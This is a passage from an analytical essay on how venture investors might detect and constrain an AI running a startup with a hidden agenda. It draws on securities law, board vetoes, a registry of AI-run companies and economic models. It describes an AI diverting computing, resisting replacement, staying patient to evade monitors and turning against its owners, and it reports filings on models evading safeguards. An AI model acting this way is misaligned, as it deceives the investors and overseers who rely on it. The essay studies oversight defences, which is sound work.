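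Premise 4 still holds if the founder doesn't know that the AI is in control. Rule 10b-5 requires an intent to deceive, or at least serious recklessness, and this founder believes the pitch. A front who poses as the decision-maker is an intermediate case. They are lying about a material fact, even if nobody has told them what the company is for.

The founder may leave the AI to answer investors' questions. Polsia's founder says its AI handled the data room and answered investors' emails. Suppose the dental company's AI does the same and gives a fund a misleading answer about the use of the money, while the founder suspects nothing. Courts generally treat a company as knowing what its responsible officers know, but it is unclear whether they would also treat it as knowing information that only its software had. If they would not, the company may have misled the fund without anyone having the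 intent the rule requires.

### Warranties

A fund can require more disclosure than the law does. Investment contracts contain warranties, in which the company promises that certain statements are true, such as that it owns its code and has disclosed all lawsuits. The fund can claim damages if one turns out to be false.

Whether an AI's hidden agenda puts the company in breach of a warranty depends on the wording. Many warranties apply only "to the company's knowledge", which usually means the knowledge of a few named people. A founder who doesn't know about the agenda can honestly sign such a warranty without breaching it. But if the company promises, without that qualification, that no AI involved in its management pursues any aim the board hasn't approved, and one does, the company is in breach even though nobody lied.

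A flat warranty gives the founder a reason to investigate before signing, and it is about the only legal device here that works on a founder who doesn't know about the AI's control. But it mostly determines who pays if the promise turns out to be false. In an American venture deal the company usually gives the warranties, so the fund would be collecting damages from a business it partly owns. A sensible founder might also refuse to sign, because nobody can currently verify such a promise. The fund would learn very little from a refusal, since founders of harmless companies should refuse too.

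### Telling people they are talking to an AI

The SEC has mostly applied its existing rules to AI. In March 2024 it settled with two investment advisers that had exaggerated their use of AI. In December 2025 its Investor Advisory Committee recommended guidance under which companies would define what they mean by AI, describe how the board oversees it and report its material effects on the business. The recommendation isn't binding, and it covers companies that already publish regular reports, which the dental company doesn't do. A statement about board oversight would be useful to investors here, because a sole director who approves everything would have to describe that arrangement.

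The EU's AI Act contains a more direct duty. From August 2026, Article 50 requires providers to design AI systems that interact with people so that those people know they are dealing with an AI, unless it's obvious. A European investor who exchanges messages with the dental company's agent should therefore learn that it is an AI. Since 2019, California has had a narrower law against using bots to deceive people into buying goods or services, but shares probably don't count as either.

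Lyzr and Polsia went well beyond such duties by advertising their agents. A company that would rather not advertise its agents can easily satisfy or avoid the duties. An investor can learn from a label on a chat window that an AI is writing, but not who makes the company's decisions, and many companies with ordinary human management use the same kind of label. If the AI drafts each message and the founder sends it, the investor is arguably dealing with the founder, and there may be nothing to label.

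### Anthropic's prospectus

Anthropic's October 2026 filing to go public is a good test of what disclosure can achieve, because few companies know as much about the AI they use. *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) counts 69,800 words of risk factors in the filing, compared with 15,600 in Meta's.

Some of the risks disclosed in Anthropic's SEC filing are close to those of an AI-run business. ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026) quotes a warning that AI systems could take harmful actions "independently and at scale" because of misalignment, badly specified objectives or self-preserving behaviour. Anthropic concedes that its safeguards are incomplete and that people or models have got around them before.

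Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* that the filing also covers Anthropic's reliance on its own models. The models write a large and growing share of the company's code and do more and more of its research, including safety research. Misaligned behaviour could undermine that work or introduce flaws into future models. Anthropic adds that its models now get around some safety techniques more easily, sometimes by hiding what they are trying to do, and that its ability to measure their alignment "may decline as a result".

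The company that trained the models is warning prospective shareholders that it may become worse at identifying the models' goals. The founder of a dental software company, who only rents such a model, can't be expected to do better.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thinks the filing still plays down the danger because it mentions existential risk only briefly and treats most alignment problems as prosaic. A stronger warning would have shown investors more about how worried Anthropic is, but not whether any particular model has a hidden agenda. Anthropic would print the same warning in either case, so by Bayes' rule it doesn't change the odds of a hidden agenda. If every AI-run business copies the warning into its own documents, as lawyers will surely advise, investors won't be able to use it to tell those businesses apart.

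Specific incidents are more informative than general warnings, and the law pushes companies to disclose them. In 2023, a federal appeals court held in a case against Facebook that a company can mislead investors by presenting a risk as hypothetical when it has already happened. Anthropic's filing describes how four of its models gained unauthorised access to outside systems during security tests. According to Mills, the company said it had found no evidence that the models pursued goals beyond their assigned tasks. This finding is useful, but it depends on measurements that Anthropic expects may get worse.

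People can disclose only what they know. The dental company's founder could write to investors: "An AI has set our prices, written our code and planned our products since 2024. I have overruled it twice." Investors would then know to ask about the AI, but even this frank statement would not reveal its aims, because the founder doesn't know them. A law can punish people for concealing what they know and require them to investigate the AI's aims, but investigating only helps if there is a method that works.

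### A registry of AI-run companies

The A-corp proposal from Arbel and colleagues would change the information required on the forms, because companies run by AI would have to register as such. An A-corp would have human owners and disclose their names, and a sale of ownership would take effect only once the parties recorded it publicly, as with land. It would also have a digital certificate, which the other side would check against a public registry in a fraction of a second when an AI signed a contract or ordered a payment. Without a valid certificate, the law would treat the company as not having acted.

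The AI manager would hold the master key and could issue limited permissions to other AIs. In one example from the article, one assistant can view network settings but not change them, while another can approve purchases of up to $100. The registry could publish these limits, so a supplier would know that an agent may spend up to $10,000 until a certain date. Every action would leave a signature, which investigators could trace through the chain of permissions to the company and its owners. At the dental company, the signatures would show which agent ordered the $400,000 of diverted computing, but not what it was for.

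Arbel and colleagues think many businesses would demand such certificates without any law, because they want somebody to pay if a deal goes wrong. But they give four reasons why voluntary checking would fall short:

- People whom an AI injures by accident never chose to deal with it, so they had no chance to check.
- A deceptive AI may present false credentials.
- Some customers, such as money launderers, want secrecy as much as the seller does.
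- Others prefer not to know. Checking costs time and may lose them the deal, and nobody can blame them for a fact they never learned.

The last of these, wilful blindness, describes venture funds uncomfortably well. Aran and Packin found that funds compete by asking fewer questions and rarely owe anyone a duty to ask more. Arbel and colleagues would therefore require AIs that take significant actions to be registered and businesses to check their credentials, with penalties that might include sharing liability for any harm. A compulsory check would help funds, because faster rivals would have to make it too.

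A company could avoid the registry by moving to another jurisdiction. LoPucki argues that companies can move so easily, and governments compete so hard for their registration fees, that no single government can regulate algorithmic control. Arbel and colleagues are more hopeful, and expect that if a few major jurisdictions acted alone, others would have strong incentives to follow.

The other, simpler way around the proposal is for a human front to type in the AI's decisions and sign them personally, since the proposal puts no new burden on humans who act for themselves. One person could do this for the decisions that matter most to a hidden agenda, such as buying a data centre, because they may come up only a dozen times a year. Nobody could do it for ten thousand customer emails.

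### Whether an A-corp would turn

A company with a hidden agenda might also register openly and follow every rule. Arbel and colleagues address this case when they answer the objection that A-corps would hasten a treacherous turn. Besides lawful income, the confiscation of assets and resistance from other A-corps, they point to self-policing. An A-corp's managers would have to guard against misaligned AIs among their subordinates, so they would develop monitoring tools that people could also use on A-corps.

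This part of the answer seems promising but incomplete. The managers would check whether subordinates share the managers' aims, which may differ from the owners'. A manager with a hidden agenda would want a tool that finds disloyal subordinates and would have good reason to keep it from the owners.

The proposal might even make it easier to keep an agenda hidden. Arbel and colleagues expect each A-corp to develop a coherent set of goals, because the AI with the master key would share real power only with AIs it trusted to pursue the same goals, and A-corps that chose badly would run out of money. They count it as an advantage that this can happen without any human knowing what the goals are. Coherent goals help a court that wants an entity it can fine, but they also mean the company has no dissenters who might alert investors. Crypto AG's secret got out largely through disgruntled insiders.

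Their point about other A-corps depends on the AIs having different aims. A thousand companies run by such AIs would have good reason to stop one of them from wrecking the markets they all depend on. But if the same two or three models ran most of the companies, a misaligned preference from training might be present in hundreds of them at once, and they might join in. The registry could help if it also recorded which model runs each company. When researchers found a hidden aim in one model, everyone could then look up which companies it ran.

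The certificates would help most after a treacherous turn had begun. If banks and cloud providers refused any A-corp whose certificate the authorities had cancelled, a company that turned hostile could be unable to buy computing within a day. An AI that understood this would wait longer, or would first use its lawful profits to buy its own machines. A patient AI would still have a valid certificate at the time of the $10 million round. Arbel and colleagues don't claim that A-corps alone would solve alignment. Their system could make a treacherous turn harder to carry out and easier to stop, and investors would know that an AI is in charge.

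## What board seats, vetoes and information rights can do

A venture fund can limit what a company does without knowing the goals of the company's AI. Along with its shares in the dental company, the fund would get control rights, which are contractual or legal powers such as votes, vetoes and board seats. Most funds ask for more of these rights than FTX's investors had.

American deals usually start from templates that the National Venture Capital Association (NVCA), the industry's trade body, publishes for free. Foley & Lardner's *Breaking Down the October 2, 2025 NVCA Updates to the Model Legal Documents* (2025) describes them as the industry benchmark. The two sides fill in the blanks and negotiate the optional clauses, so the templates show what a fund can reasonably ask for, though it may get less.

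A company's first investors often get almost none of these rights. They commonly buy SAFEs (simple agreements for future equity), which carry no board seat and turn into shares when the company next sells shares at a set price. In early 2025, about 90% of the rounds that companies on Carta raised before their first priced share sale used SAFEs. Most of the rest used convertible notes, which are loans that don't normally carry a board seat either. The dental company's AI could therefore have been in charge for a couple of years before any investor joined the board. A $10 million Series A is normally a priced sale that gives investors these rights.

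### A seat on the board

NVCA's *Certificate of Incorporation*, a template for a company's charter, lets the preferred shareholders (the investors) elect some directors and the common shareholders (mostly founders and staff) elect others. Both groups vote together on any remaining seats. The investors keep their seats however the company performs, as long as enough preferred shares are outstanding, and the common shareholders can't remove the investors' directors without cause.

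A director votes on the budget, large commitments and who should be chief executive. Delaware law also gives directors broad access to the company's records, so the founder would struggle to refuse a director who wanted to read the AI's instructions. But if the founder and a friend hold the other two seats on a board of three, they can outvote the fund's director.

Before each board meeting at the dental company, the director would receive papers, probably written by the AI, showing that revenue had risen again. Most directors would ask a few questions about competitors and approve the budget.

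Legal duties would also constrain a director who thought the AI might harm outsiders. According to NVCA's notes, a director whom investors appoint still owes duties to the company and all its shareholders. The director would find it hard to show that shutting down a profitable system to protect outsiders serves the shareholders, unless they could argue that the harm would eventually ruin the company too. Shareholders can generally vote in their own interest, so the fund has more freedom when it uses a veto than when its director votes.

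### Vetoes

The charter also lists actions the company can't take without the consent of a set share of the preferred shareholders. They can block any of these actions when the company proposes it, whether the company is thriving or nearly bankrupt. The examples below follow the template in use in late 2024.

| Needs the investors' consent | What this would stop | What the usual wording leaves open |
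|---|---|---|
| Issuing new shares | Giving a stake to a company that serves the AI's aim | Paying that company as a supplier |
| Borrowing above a set amount | Borrowing $5 million to build a data centre | Equipment leases, bank credit lines and ordinary bills |
| Owning part of a subsidiary | A joint venture with outsiders | A subsidiary the company owns outright |
| Selling nearly all the assets, merging or closing down | Moving the whole business elsewhere | Selling or licensing smaller assets |
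| Paying dividends or buying back shares | Sending cash out through a friendly shareholder | Reinvesting all the profits |
| Changing the size of the board | Adding directors to outvote the fund | Persuading the directors already there |

These vetoes are the best reason to think investors can stop a plan they don't understand. The fund can refuse a $5 million loan for the data centre because it dislikes debt, and the AI's plan then fails even if nobody learns what the data centre was for.

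Many investors also require a director they appointed to approve a second list of decisions, typically contracts above a certain value, changes of senior executives, moves into a new line of business and sales of important technology. This helps fill the gaps in the last column, but a limit on single contracts is easy to get around. If contracts above $250,000 need approval, the AI can still buy $960,000 of computing a year without approval by placing monthly orders of $80,000. With a limit on the year's total, this spending would need approval.

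The fund in the dental company's Series A might not get either list in full. According to Built In's *Founders' Cheatsheet*, vetoes tend to be more limited in seed and Series A rounds, to spare young companies paperwork and legal fees, and the list grows as they raise more money.

A company may also ignore a veto and act without asking. In 2010 a Delaware court refused to cancel promissory notes that a company had issued in breach of a veto, because cancelling them would have done more harm than awarding damages to the investor. NVCA's template therefore offers wording that makes a forbidden act void from the start, and Delaware courts have since enforced similar wording in other agreements. Such wording works well for shares, which a court can cancel, but less well for computing that the AI has already used.

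An AI that is reinvesting profits would occasionally propose something these vetoes cover, usually with a respectable business case, but one that is waiting has no reason to propose anything on the list.

### Accounts and inspections

Information rights entitle investors to reports on a fixed schedule. NVCA's *Investors' Rights Agreement* (2025) gives every investor above a negotiated size annual accounts within 180 days of the year's end and quarterly accounts within 45 days of the quarter's end. Monthly accounts, an outside audit and an explanation of any large departures from the budget are optional.

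The budget comparison may not reveal the $400,000 of diverted computing, because the AI probably drafts the budget. If it puts the $400,000 into the computing line in December and the board approves it, the spending will match the plan.

Larger investors can also visit the company, read its books and question its officers when they reasonably ask to. Two exceptions limit this right severely for anyone curious about an AI:

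- The company doesn't have to create new information. A test of what the AI would do with more money is new information.
- The company can withhold whatever it reasonably and in good faith considers a trade secret or confidential. The AI's instructions, memory and logs would usually qualify.

The fund also cannot rely on Delaware's general right of shareholders to inspect a company's records, because investors who sign the template waive it until the company lists its shares. NVCA's notes justify the waiver on the grounds that large investors have contractual rights and small ones mainly need to know what share they own. This is reasonable for an ordinary start-up, where forty angel investors might otherwise ask for the customer list.

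Confidentiality is another limit. An investor may use what it learns only to monitor its own investment, with exceptions such as disclosures the law requires. If an investor noticed something odd about the AI, it could tell its lawyers, but it might breach the contract by warning other companies that use the same model.

A fund could negotiate for more, and some of the template's optional clauses are good starting points. One requires the company to make reasonable efforts to limit access to its systems and sensitive data to those who need it. Another, which NVCA put together in October 2025, has the company adopt a list of governance policies and review it with the board every year. The parties can tailor the list, so they could add a policy on what the AI may do without approval and who reads its logs. But the founder of a well-run company with several interested funds might decline and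 choose one that asks for less.

### Money in stages

A fund can also hold back part of the money. Since October 2025, NVCA's templates have included terms for investments that a fund pays in stages, either on set dates or when the company reaches a milestone. The fund might pay the dental company $4 million upfront and the other $6 million when it has 1,200 clinics as customers. An AI that is good at selling software would reach that milestone and get the $6 million. The fund would learn more from a milestone that concerned the AI itself, such as the company running for a week without it.

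Successive funding rounds work the same way on a larger scale. Broughman and Wansley call the standard academic account of venture investing the "monitor model" in *Risk Seeking Governance*. In this model, investors know that founders may run a company for their own benefit, so they give founders shares, provide the money over several rounds, buy preferred stock and sit on the board. A founder who will need more money next year has good reason to treat this year's investors well.

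This pressure depends on the company running out of money. A company that has $10 million and loses $500,000 a month must find more within 20 months. If it starts making $100,000 a month instead, it no longer has to raise money, and investors lose the chance to ask new questions or demand new terms. An AI may still choose to raise another round to grow quickly, but if it wants to be left alone, it can grow a bit more slowly and fund that growth from profits.

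Investors have one way to increase scrutiny of a successful company, which is to demand a public listing. The NVCA agreement lets holders of a majority of the investors' shares do this after a set period, typically three to five years, if the share offering would be large enough. Investors rarely use this right, because a listing that management opposes is hard to sell. Their contractual information rights also end when the company lists, since everyone then gets the same public reports.

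### Control that follows results

Some control rights depend on how well the company performs. In *Financial Contracting Theory Meets the Real World* (2003), the economists Steven Kaplan and Per Strömberg examined the contracts for 213 investments by 14 American venture firms in 119 companies. The contracts allocated votes, board seats, rights to profits and liquidation rights separately, and often made them depend on financial results or other measures of progress.

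Control consistently depended on how well the company did. If it did badly, the venture investors got full control. As results improved, the founder kept or regained more control. If the company did very well, the investors kept their share of the profits but gave up most of their control.

This arrangement makes sense for human founders. Poor results may mean the founder is incompetent, lazy or looting the company, and in each case investors want to step in. Good results suggest that the founder, who owns a lot of shares, is working for everyone's benefit, and interference would probably make things worse.

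Suppose the dental company's contract lets the fund appoint a majority of the board if annual revenue drops below $3 million. With revenue at $5 million and rising, the fund can't use that right, even though this is when an AI with a hidden agenda would have the most money to work with. The clause would take control away from an incompetent AI within a year or two, but it wouldn't protect investors from a competent one that kept revenue high.

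The contracts in the study date from before 2003, and investors have since accepted less control from the start. Investors controlled the board at 60% of companies after the second round of funding in 2003 but only 25% in 2013, according to research cited in *Venture Fraud* (Dyck, Fang and colleagues, 2026). *Venture Fraud* finds that the trend has continued.

### Founder-controlled boards and fraud

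*Venture Fraud* also has the best evidence on whether it matters who controls the board. Alexander Dyck, who co-wrote the estimate that two-thirds of frauds at large companies go undetected, worked with new co-authors to assemble 614 fraud cases at American start-ups founded since 2000. The cases come from regulators, prosecutors, private lawsuits and news reports. All involve an alleged misstatement or omission about something important, but not all ended in a finding of guilt. The researchers class 512 as enforced, which includes settlements, and most of the others are lawsuits that courts dismissed or plaintiffs withdrew.

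The researchers then followed almost 79,000 venture-backed companies, including 519 of the fraud cases, year by year from their founding to find what predicted the start of a fraud. They used the start date because the date of discovery depends partly on who is looking. They counted a board as founder-controlled if founders and executives held more than half the seats, or exactly half while investors held fewer. They also adjusted for the company's industry, age, valuation and money raised.

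Companies with founder-controlled boards were 88% more likely to commit fraud than those where investors had control or shared it. In an average year, detected fraud began at about one company in 1,500, so the difference is roughly five extra frauds a year per 10,000 companies.

The researchers call this analysis "correlational and not causal". A founder who is planning a fraud may first secure control of the board, or a boom may give founders more bargaining power and more temptation to commit fraud. The link remains when the researchers compare the same company at different times, so it can't just be that some companies have dishonest founders from the start. But changes in a company's circumstances can still affect both its board and its honesty.

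Governance measures had 5.6 times the explanatory power of the founders' characteristics. Founders' age, education and gender predicted almost nothing once the researchers accounted for governance. These results call into question the practice of spending diligence hours on the founder and then letting the founder control the board.

Each additional investor was associated with an 8.4% higher rate of fraud, perhaps because each investor expects another to do the monitoring. A dental company with fifteen funds among its shareholders may have less effective oversight than one with three.

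How far this applies to a hidden agenda depends on what the AI is doing. In 19% of the study's cases from the Securities and Exchange Commission, someone had misrepresented how the company used its money. That is close to diversion, which an investor-controlled board would probably also make harder. If the AI isn't diverting anything, the comparison is weaker. Fraud in the study means misleading someone, often under pressure to justify a high valuation, and an AI that meets its targets honestly doesn't face that pressure.

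Board control might still help indirectly. Dyck, Fang and colleagues stress that it lets investors initiate action, while a veto only lets them refuse what the company proposes. Directors who control the board can order an outside review of the AI because one of them feels uneasy, even if nothing has visibly gone wrong.

### Formal and real authority

A board's power to order a review is of little use if the board never sees a reason to order one. Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole explained why in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (1997). They distinguished formal authority, which is the right to decide, from real authority, which is effective control over decisions and goes to whoever has the information.

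In their model, a principal and an agent choose among several projects, some of them disastrous. The principal has formal authority over the choice. Each side may or may not learn what the projects would lead to. If the principal learns this, he picks a project and the agent's opinion doesn't matter. If only the agent learns it, the agent recommends a project and the principal accepts, because choosing blindly could be a disaster and the agent's favourite is often good for the principal too. If neither learns anything, they undertake no project.

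Let *E* be the probability that the principal is informed and *e* the probability that the agent is. Then:

chance that the agent's choice prevails = (1 − *E*) × *e*

If a board understands 40% of the decisions before it and a human manager understands half, the manager's choice prevails in 0.6 × 0.5, or 30%, of cases. Suppose an AI that understands 95% of the decisions replaces the manager, in a business so fast and technical that the board understands only 5%. The AI's choice then prevails in 0.95 × 0.95, or about 90%, of cases, even though the board has the same votes as before.

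The board has good reason to approve these recommendations even when it doesn't understand them. If nine in ten are good for the shareholders, rejecting every one it didn't understand would wreck the company. But the board approves the tenth for the same reason, and an AI with a hidden agenda needs only that approval to pursue it.

Aghion and Tirole list conditions that give a subordinate more real authority, including an overloaded superior, urgent decisions, a good reputation and several superiors. The dental company meets all four conditions. Its investor director may sit on eight other boards, and its AI changes prices overnight, has been right for three years, and answers to a founder and several funds.

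In the model, close supervision discourages effort, because an agent who expects to be overruled does less to find good projects. That is a problem with a proud human founder, but an AI may well work just as hard if the board questions everything, so directors have less reason to hold back. They would still need information that doesn't come from the AI. For the few decisions that matter most, they could pay an outside engineer to examine the alternatives, including the ones the AI left out. A second AI could help with the rest, though Anthropic's shop showed that a second copy of the same model may add little.

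### Replacing the AI

A board can also remove whoever is running the company by majority vote, without proof of wrongdoing. In principle, removal works against every kind of hidden agenda, including one that nobody has identified.

Investors' power over human founders is often weaker than it looks. Founders own shares, elect directors and have loyal staff, and some venture firms have promised not to remove them. Dyck, Fang and colleagues include the payments company Bolt among their cases. A lawsuit against Bolt alleged that its founder borrowed $30 million against the company's assets, failed to repay it and removed directors who tried to protect the company. The suit was settled in 2024.

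An AI has none of these defences. It owns no shares, has no employment contract and can't sue for unfair dismissal. If the founder doesn't know about a hidden agenda, the fund's director only has to persuade them that a change would be prudent. A founder knowingly acting as a front for the AI might refuse, or ask the AI what to say. But if the fund controls the board, the directors can suspend the AI the same day without the founder's agreement.

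Investors would hesitate to replace the AI because doing so could disrupt the business. The AI wrote the code, and perhaps nobody else has ever read it. It also has the information on which clinics are unhappy and why each one pays what it does. If the company has four human employees, they can't take over the AI's work while a new system learns the business. Several hundred dental practices would notice within an hour if their appointment books stopped working. The AI can become this hard to replace without trying to, because the company saves money by not employing people who understand its software.

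Suppose the fund's $10 million bought a fifth of the company, so that the whole is worth $50 million, and that a hidden agenda would eventually cost the shareholders everything. Let *p* be the probability that the present AI has such an agenda and *q* the probability that its replacement has one. Replacing the AI is worthwhile for the shareholders if:

(*p* − *q*) × $50 million > cost of replacement

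The table sets *q* at 3.3%, the share of sound companies with a hidden agenda in the invented example of a thousand applicants.

| Cost of replacing the AI | How probable a hidden agenda must be |
|---|---|
| $500,000 | More than 4.3% |
| $2 million | More than 7.3% |
| $10 million | More than 23.3% |

At $10 million, the directors would need a strong suspicion before they acted, and a profitable company gives them little reason for one. With no evidence about this particular AI, *p* equals *q*, so they would gain nothing by replacing it, even for free. If the new system runs on the same underlying model, it may have the same aims, so *q* rises along with *p*.

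Replacing an AI that nobody suspects has a benefit the calculation leaves out: it could interrupt an agenda that takes ten years to carry out. If the company switched to a different developer's model every two years, each new model might have odd aims of its own, but it would have no particular reason to continue its predecessor's plan. This isn't a complete defence, because the old AI could leave notes or hidden code behind. Regular switching also costs money that competitors don't spend.

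Investors can do most about how hard the AI is to replace, and the best time to act is before they invest. The fund could make its second payment depend on the company documenting its software, keeping its customer records in a form another system can read, and running for a week each year without the AI. Companies already rehearse for fires and data loss, so asking for this doesn't accuse anyone. Even a founder who isn't worried about hidden agendas in AI has a good reason to agree, because the AI's developer might double its prices.

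## How a hidden agenda could still show

The dental company's directors wouldn't pay to replace the AI unless they strongly suspected it of having a hidden agenda, and good results can't give them a reason to suspect one. One reply to this argument is that pursuing a hidden agenda costs money, so the company should earn less than it could, and somebody should eventually notice.

### What diversion costs

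Pinter (2026), in *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline*, puts this reply into an economic model. Pinter works at the Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks. In the model, a firm owns a fixed amount of computing capacity, *A*, and hands it to an AI agent. The agent diverts an amount *b* to a task the owner didn't authorise and uses the rest for the firm's work. It cares about the firm's profit, but also about a "proxy score" that it earns from the unauthorised task. For example, a coding agent might spend computing on passing performance tests without producing the software the firm wanted. The agent chooses *b* to maximise:

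*m* × Π(*A* − *b*) + ψ × log(1 + *b*/*b*₀)

Here Π is the firm's profit, which depends on the capacity left for useful work, and *m* is the share of profit that the agent expects to survive a "common loss", a disaster that hits many firms at once. ψ is the weight the agent gives to the proxy score, and *b*₀ determines how quickly further diversion loses its appeal.

Diverting one more unit adds ψ/(*b*₀ + *b*) to the agent's score. In a simplified case where every unit of useful capacity earns the same profit, π, it also costs the agent *m*π in expected profit. The agent diverts until the two are equal, which happens at:

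*b* = ψ/(*m*π) − *b*₀

The table uses ψ = 10, *b*₀ = 1 and a capacity of 20 units.

| Profit per unit (π) | Share expected to survive (*m*) | Units diverted (*b*) | Profit given up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 4 | 8 out of 40 |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 5 out of 100 |
| 10 | 1 | 0 | None |
| 2 | 0.9 | 4.6 | 9.1 out of 40 |

The agent diverts less computing when π, the firm's profit from one more unit of computing, is higher. When π is 10, it diverts nothing, although its objective is as misaligned as before. But a firm can make a lot of money overall while earning almost nothing from an extra server. Managing appointment books for several hundred dental clinics, for example, doesn't take much computing. If the dental company already has more than enough, its AI could divert some with almost no effect on profits, and nobody would see a loss in the accounts.

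Even a large loss may be hard to see. A firm that earns 32 instead of 40 has lost a fifth of its profit, but investors see only the 32. To notice the loss, they would have to know what the firm should have earned. They can't easily infer that from other young software companies, whose profits differ by far more than a fifth.

Pinter's full model covers a whole economy, in which market prices partly discourage diversion. If agents everywhere divert more computing, firms have less useful computing for their staff to work with, so they want fewer staff and wages fall. Each remaining unit of useful computing then earns more, which makes further diversion less attractive. Pinter calls this the price-discipline channel.

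However, diversion makes a common disaster more likely, which would destroy profits but not the agent's proxy score. As *m* falls, the agent therefore gives profit relatively less weight and diverts more, as the last row of the table shows. If this effect is strong enough, the economy can have several equilibria. In one of Pinter's illustrations, where a disaster destroys 99% of output, agents might divert about 3%, 35% or 87% of capacity, depending on how much they expect other agents to divert.

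Pinter also asked four language models for plausible values. Their central estimates imply that agents would divert between 1% and 6.6% of capacity. If the dental company spends $4 million on computing, that is roughly $40,000 to $265,000. This is weak evidence, because the models' guesses about diversion largely determine the result.

Owners in the model can pay for verification, such as hidden tests that make it harder for an agent to get credit for code that only looks right. Verification lowers ψ, and in the simplified case, halving ψ to 5 cuts diversion from 4 units to 1.5 when the profit per unit is 2. But if every firm verifies more, useful production expands and wages rise, which makes useful computing less profitable and partly reverses the drop in diversion. Pinter finds that more verification doesn't necessarily leave people better off, unless firms pay for it by buying slightly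 less computing. A single dental software company is too small to affect wages, so it would get nearly the full benefit of its own tests.

One of the model's assumptions limits how well it applies to hidden agendas. The model assumes that the owner knows what the agent wants but can't control how it uses the computing. Someone who knows that an agent likes passing tests can write better tests, but the dental company's investors don't know what to test for. Pinter leaves private information for later work.

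The other assumption is that the agent gets its reward as soon as it diverts. An AI that is waiting diverts nothing now, so no profit is missing. If two expansions are equally good for the owners and the AI picks the one more useful to its own agenda, the owners lose nothing measurable. Cost is therefore a reason to expect diversion to show, but it won't help investors much with the other two agendas.

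### Six possible signs

The table lists other ways a hidden agenda might show. Its entries are judgements, because nobody has a sample of companies with hidden agendas to study.

| Sign | Which agenda could produce it | Who would probably see it |
|---|---|---|
| Unexplained computing bills | Diverting | Whoever pays the cloud provider, then the auditor |
| Contracts with connected companies | Diverting or reinvesting | The auditor and the investors' lawyers |
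| Refusal to pay out cash | Reinvesting or waiting | The board |
| Resistance to an audit or to replacing the AI | Any of the three | The board and outside engineers |
| Unusual demands for control | Reinvesting or waiting | The investors' lawyers |
| A founder who can't explain decisions | Any of the three | Anyone who questions the founder closely |

What a sign is worth depends on how often honest start-ups show it too, and there is very little evidence on that.

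Honest companies do have strange computing bills. Lazarus (2026), in *Vinod Khosla wanted ‘every available dollar’ of Runlayer’s funding round*, reports that one company's AI agent ran in a loop and used up the company's annual AI-computing budget in a weekend. The article also mentions reports that as many as 78% of people who use AI at work may use tools their company doesn't know about. Both claims help sell Runlayer's product, which monitors AI agents, but they are plausible.

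Diversion is more likely to appear as a higher cost per clinic than necessary than as the sudden jump in the bill that a runaway loop produces. An outside engineer could check for this by rerunning a normal month's work on a test system. If the company pays $333,000 a month and the rerun costs $300,000, the $33,000 monthly difference might be the $400,000 a year that the AI is diverting. It could equally be backups, testing and waste, since a tenth is not much waste for a young company.

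A connected company is one that shares owners, directors or family ties with the business or its founder. Honest start-ups have a few contracts with connected companies, because founders rent rooms from relatives and buy design work from friends. The price helps to distinguish these contracts from diversion. If the dental company pays a connected supplier $30,000 a month for hosting that three others would sell for $18,000, the supplier is getting $12,000 a month for nothing. An AI that is reinvesting might pay a fair price, but the supplier might then spend the money on something odd, such as a data centre that dentists don't need. FTX's dealings with Alameda show how much people can uncover by looking into transactions between connected companies.

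A young company's refusal to pay out cash is almost no evidence of a hidden agenda. Few start-ups pay dividends, and investors would wonder what was wrong with one that did. Suppose that all six of the companies with hidden agendas in the earlier example refuse, and so do 95% of the other 274. A refusal then raises the chance of a hidden agenda from 2.1% to 2.3%. It is stronger evidence in a ten-year-old company with slow growth, $30 million in the bank and no plan for it. Even then there can be innocent explanations, and Apple, for example, went more than fifteen years without paying a dividend.

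Resistance to replacement is probably the most informative of the six. An AI that has only the owners' goals loses nothing if a better system takes over, but one with its own long-term aim may lose any chance of achieving it. Accepting replacement is therefore harder for an AI with a hidden agenda, as education was for the less able workers in Spence's model.

A founder or an AI may also resist for honest reasons. The founder may dread the disruption, worry about leaks or think an audit costs too much, and an AI that warns of a $2 million bill for replacing it may be right. The board can check such warnings by running the company without the AI for a week. If the AI predicted that half the clinics would be unable to book patients, but the clinics hardly notice the change, its forecast was wrong. Honest forecasters are often wrong too, but this error is worth investigating because it favored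 keeping the AI in place.

An AI with a hidden agenda might also accept such a test calmly, since a patient AI would lose very little by waiting out a rehearsal that everyone knows will end within days.

Honest founders often demand control because they like being in charge. A term that protects the AI system is stranger than one that protects the founder. An honest company might sign a long contract for an AI model to get a discount, but it would normally want a way out. A clause that prevents the board from changing the system for ten years, or requires an unfamiliar company to approve the change, would need a good explanation.

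A founder who can't say why prices went up 8% in March probably didn't set them. That is good evidence about who runs the company, but it is a poor guide to whether the AI has a hidden agenda, because an uninformed founder with a harmless AI would be just as unable to explain the increase. Such founders will become more common as more companies let AI systems make decisions. It would be more worrying if the founder couldn't get a reason that anyone else could check. "The AI recommended it, and here are the results from forty clinics where we tried it" is a good answer because other people can check the results.

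### Flagging the funded companies

An investor could combine these signs into a single test. Suppose the test flags 30% of the six funded companies with a hidden agenda and 5% of the other 274. The rates are invented, like the companies. On average the results would be:

| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden agenda | 1.8 | 4.2 |
| No hidden agenda | 13.7 | 260.3 |
| Chance of a hidden agenda | 11.6% | 1.6% |

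If a company is flagged, the chance that it has a hidden agenda rises from 2.1% to 11.6%. By the earlier calculation, that is enough to justify replacing the AI if doing so costs $2 million, but not if it costs $10 million. Almost nine in ten flagged companies have no hidden agenda, so an investor who accused them all would usually be wrong. Passing the test lowers the chance only slightly, from 2.1% to 1.6%.

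The 30% is also an average, and it may hide large differences between agendas. Suppose two of the six AIs are diverting, two are reinvesting and two are waiting, and the test flags them at rates of 70%, 15% and 5% respectively. The test still flags 1.8 companies, but 1.4 of them have an AI that is diverting. It flags a waiting AI as often as it flags a company with no hidden agenda, so it is useless for detecting that agenda. Of the 4.2 hidden agendas it misses, 3.6 are in companies where the AI is reinvesting or waiting.

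The other 274 companies include ten frauds and 90 weak businesses, which are more likely than sound, honest companies to have odd bills and evasive founders. If the test flags half the frauds, 10% of the weak businesses and 5% of the sound, honest companies, it flags 22.7 companies without a hidden agenda. The chance that a flagged company has one then falls to 7.3%.

This is partly good news for the investor, because the test now finds five frauds, and frauds lose the investor money long before a patient AI does. Few funds would pay much for a test that found only hidden agendas, but a fund might well pay for one that also finds ordinary fraud. Whoever follows up a strange bill will do so whatever its cause.

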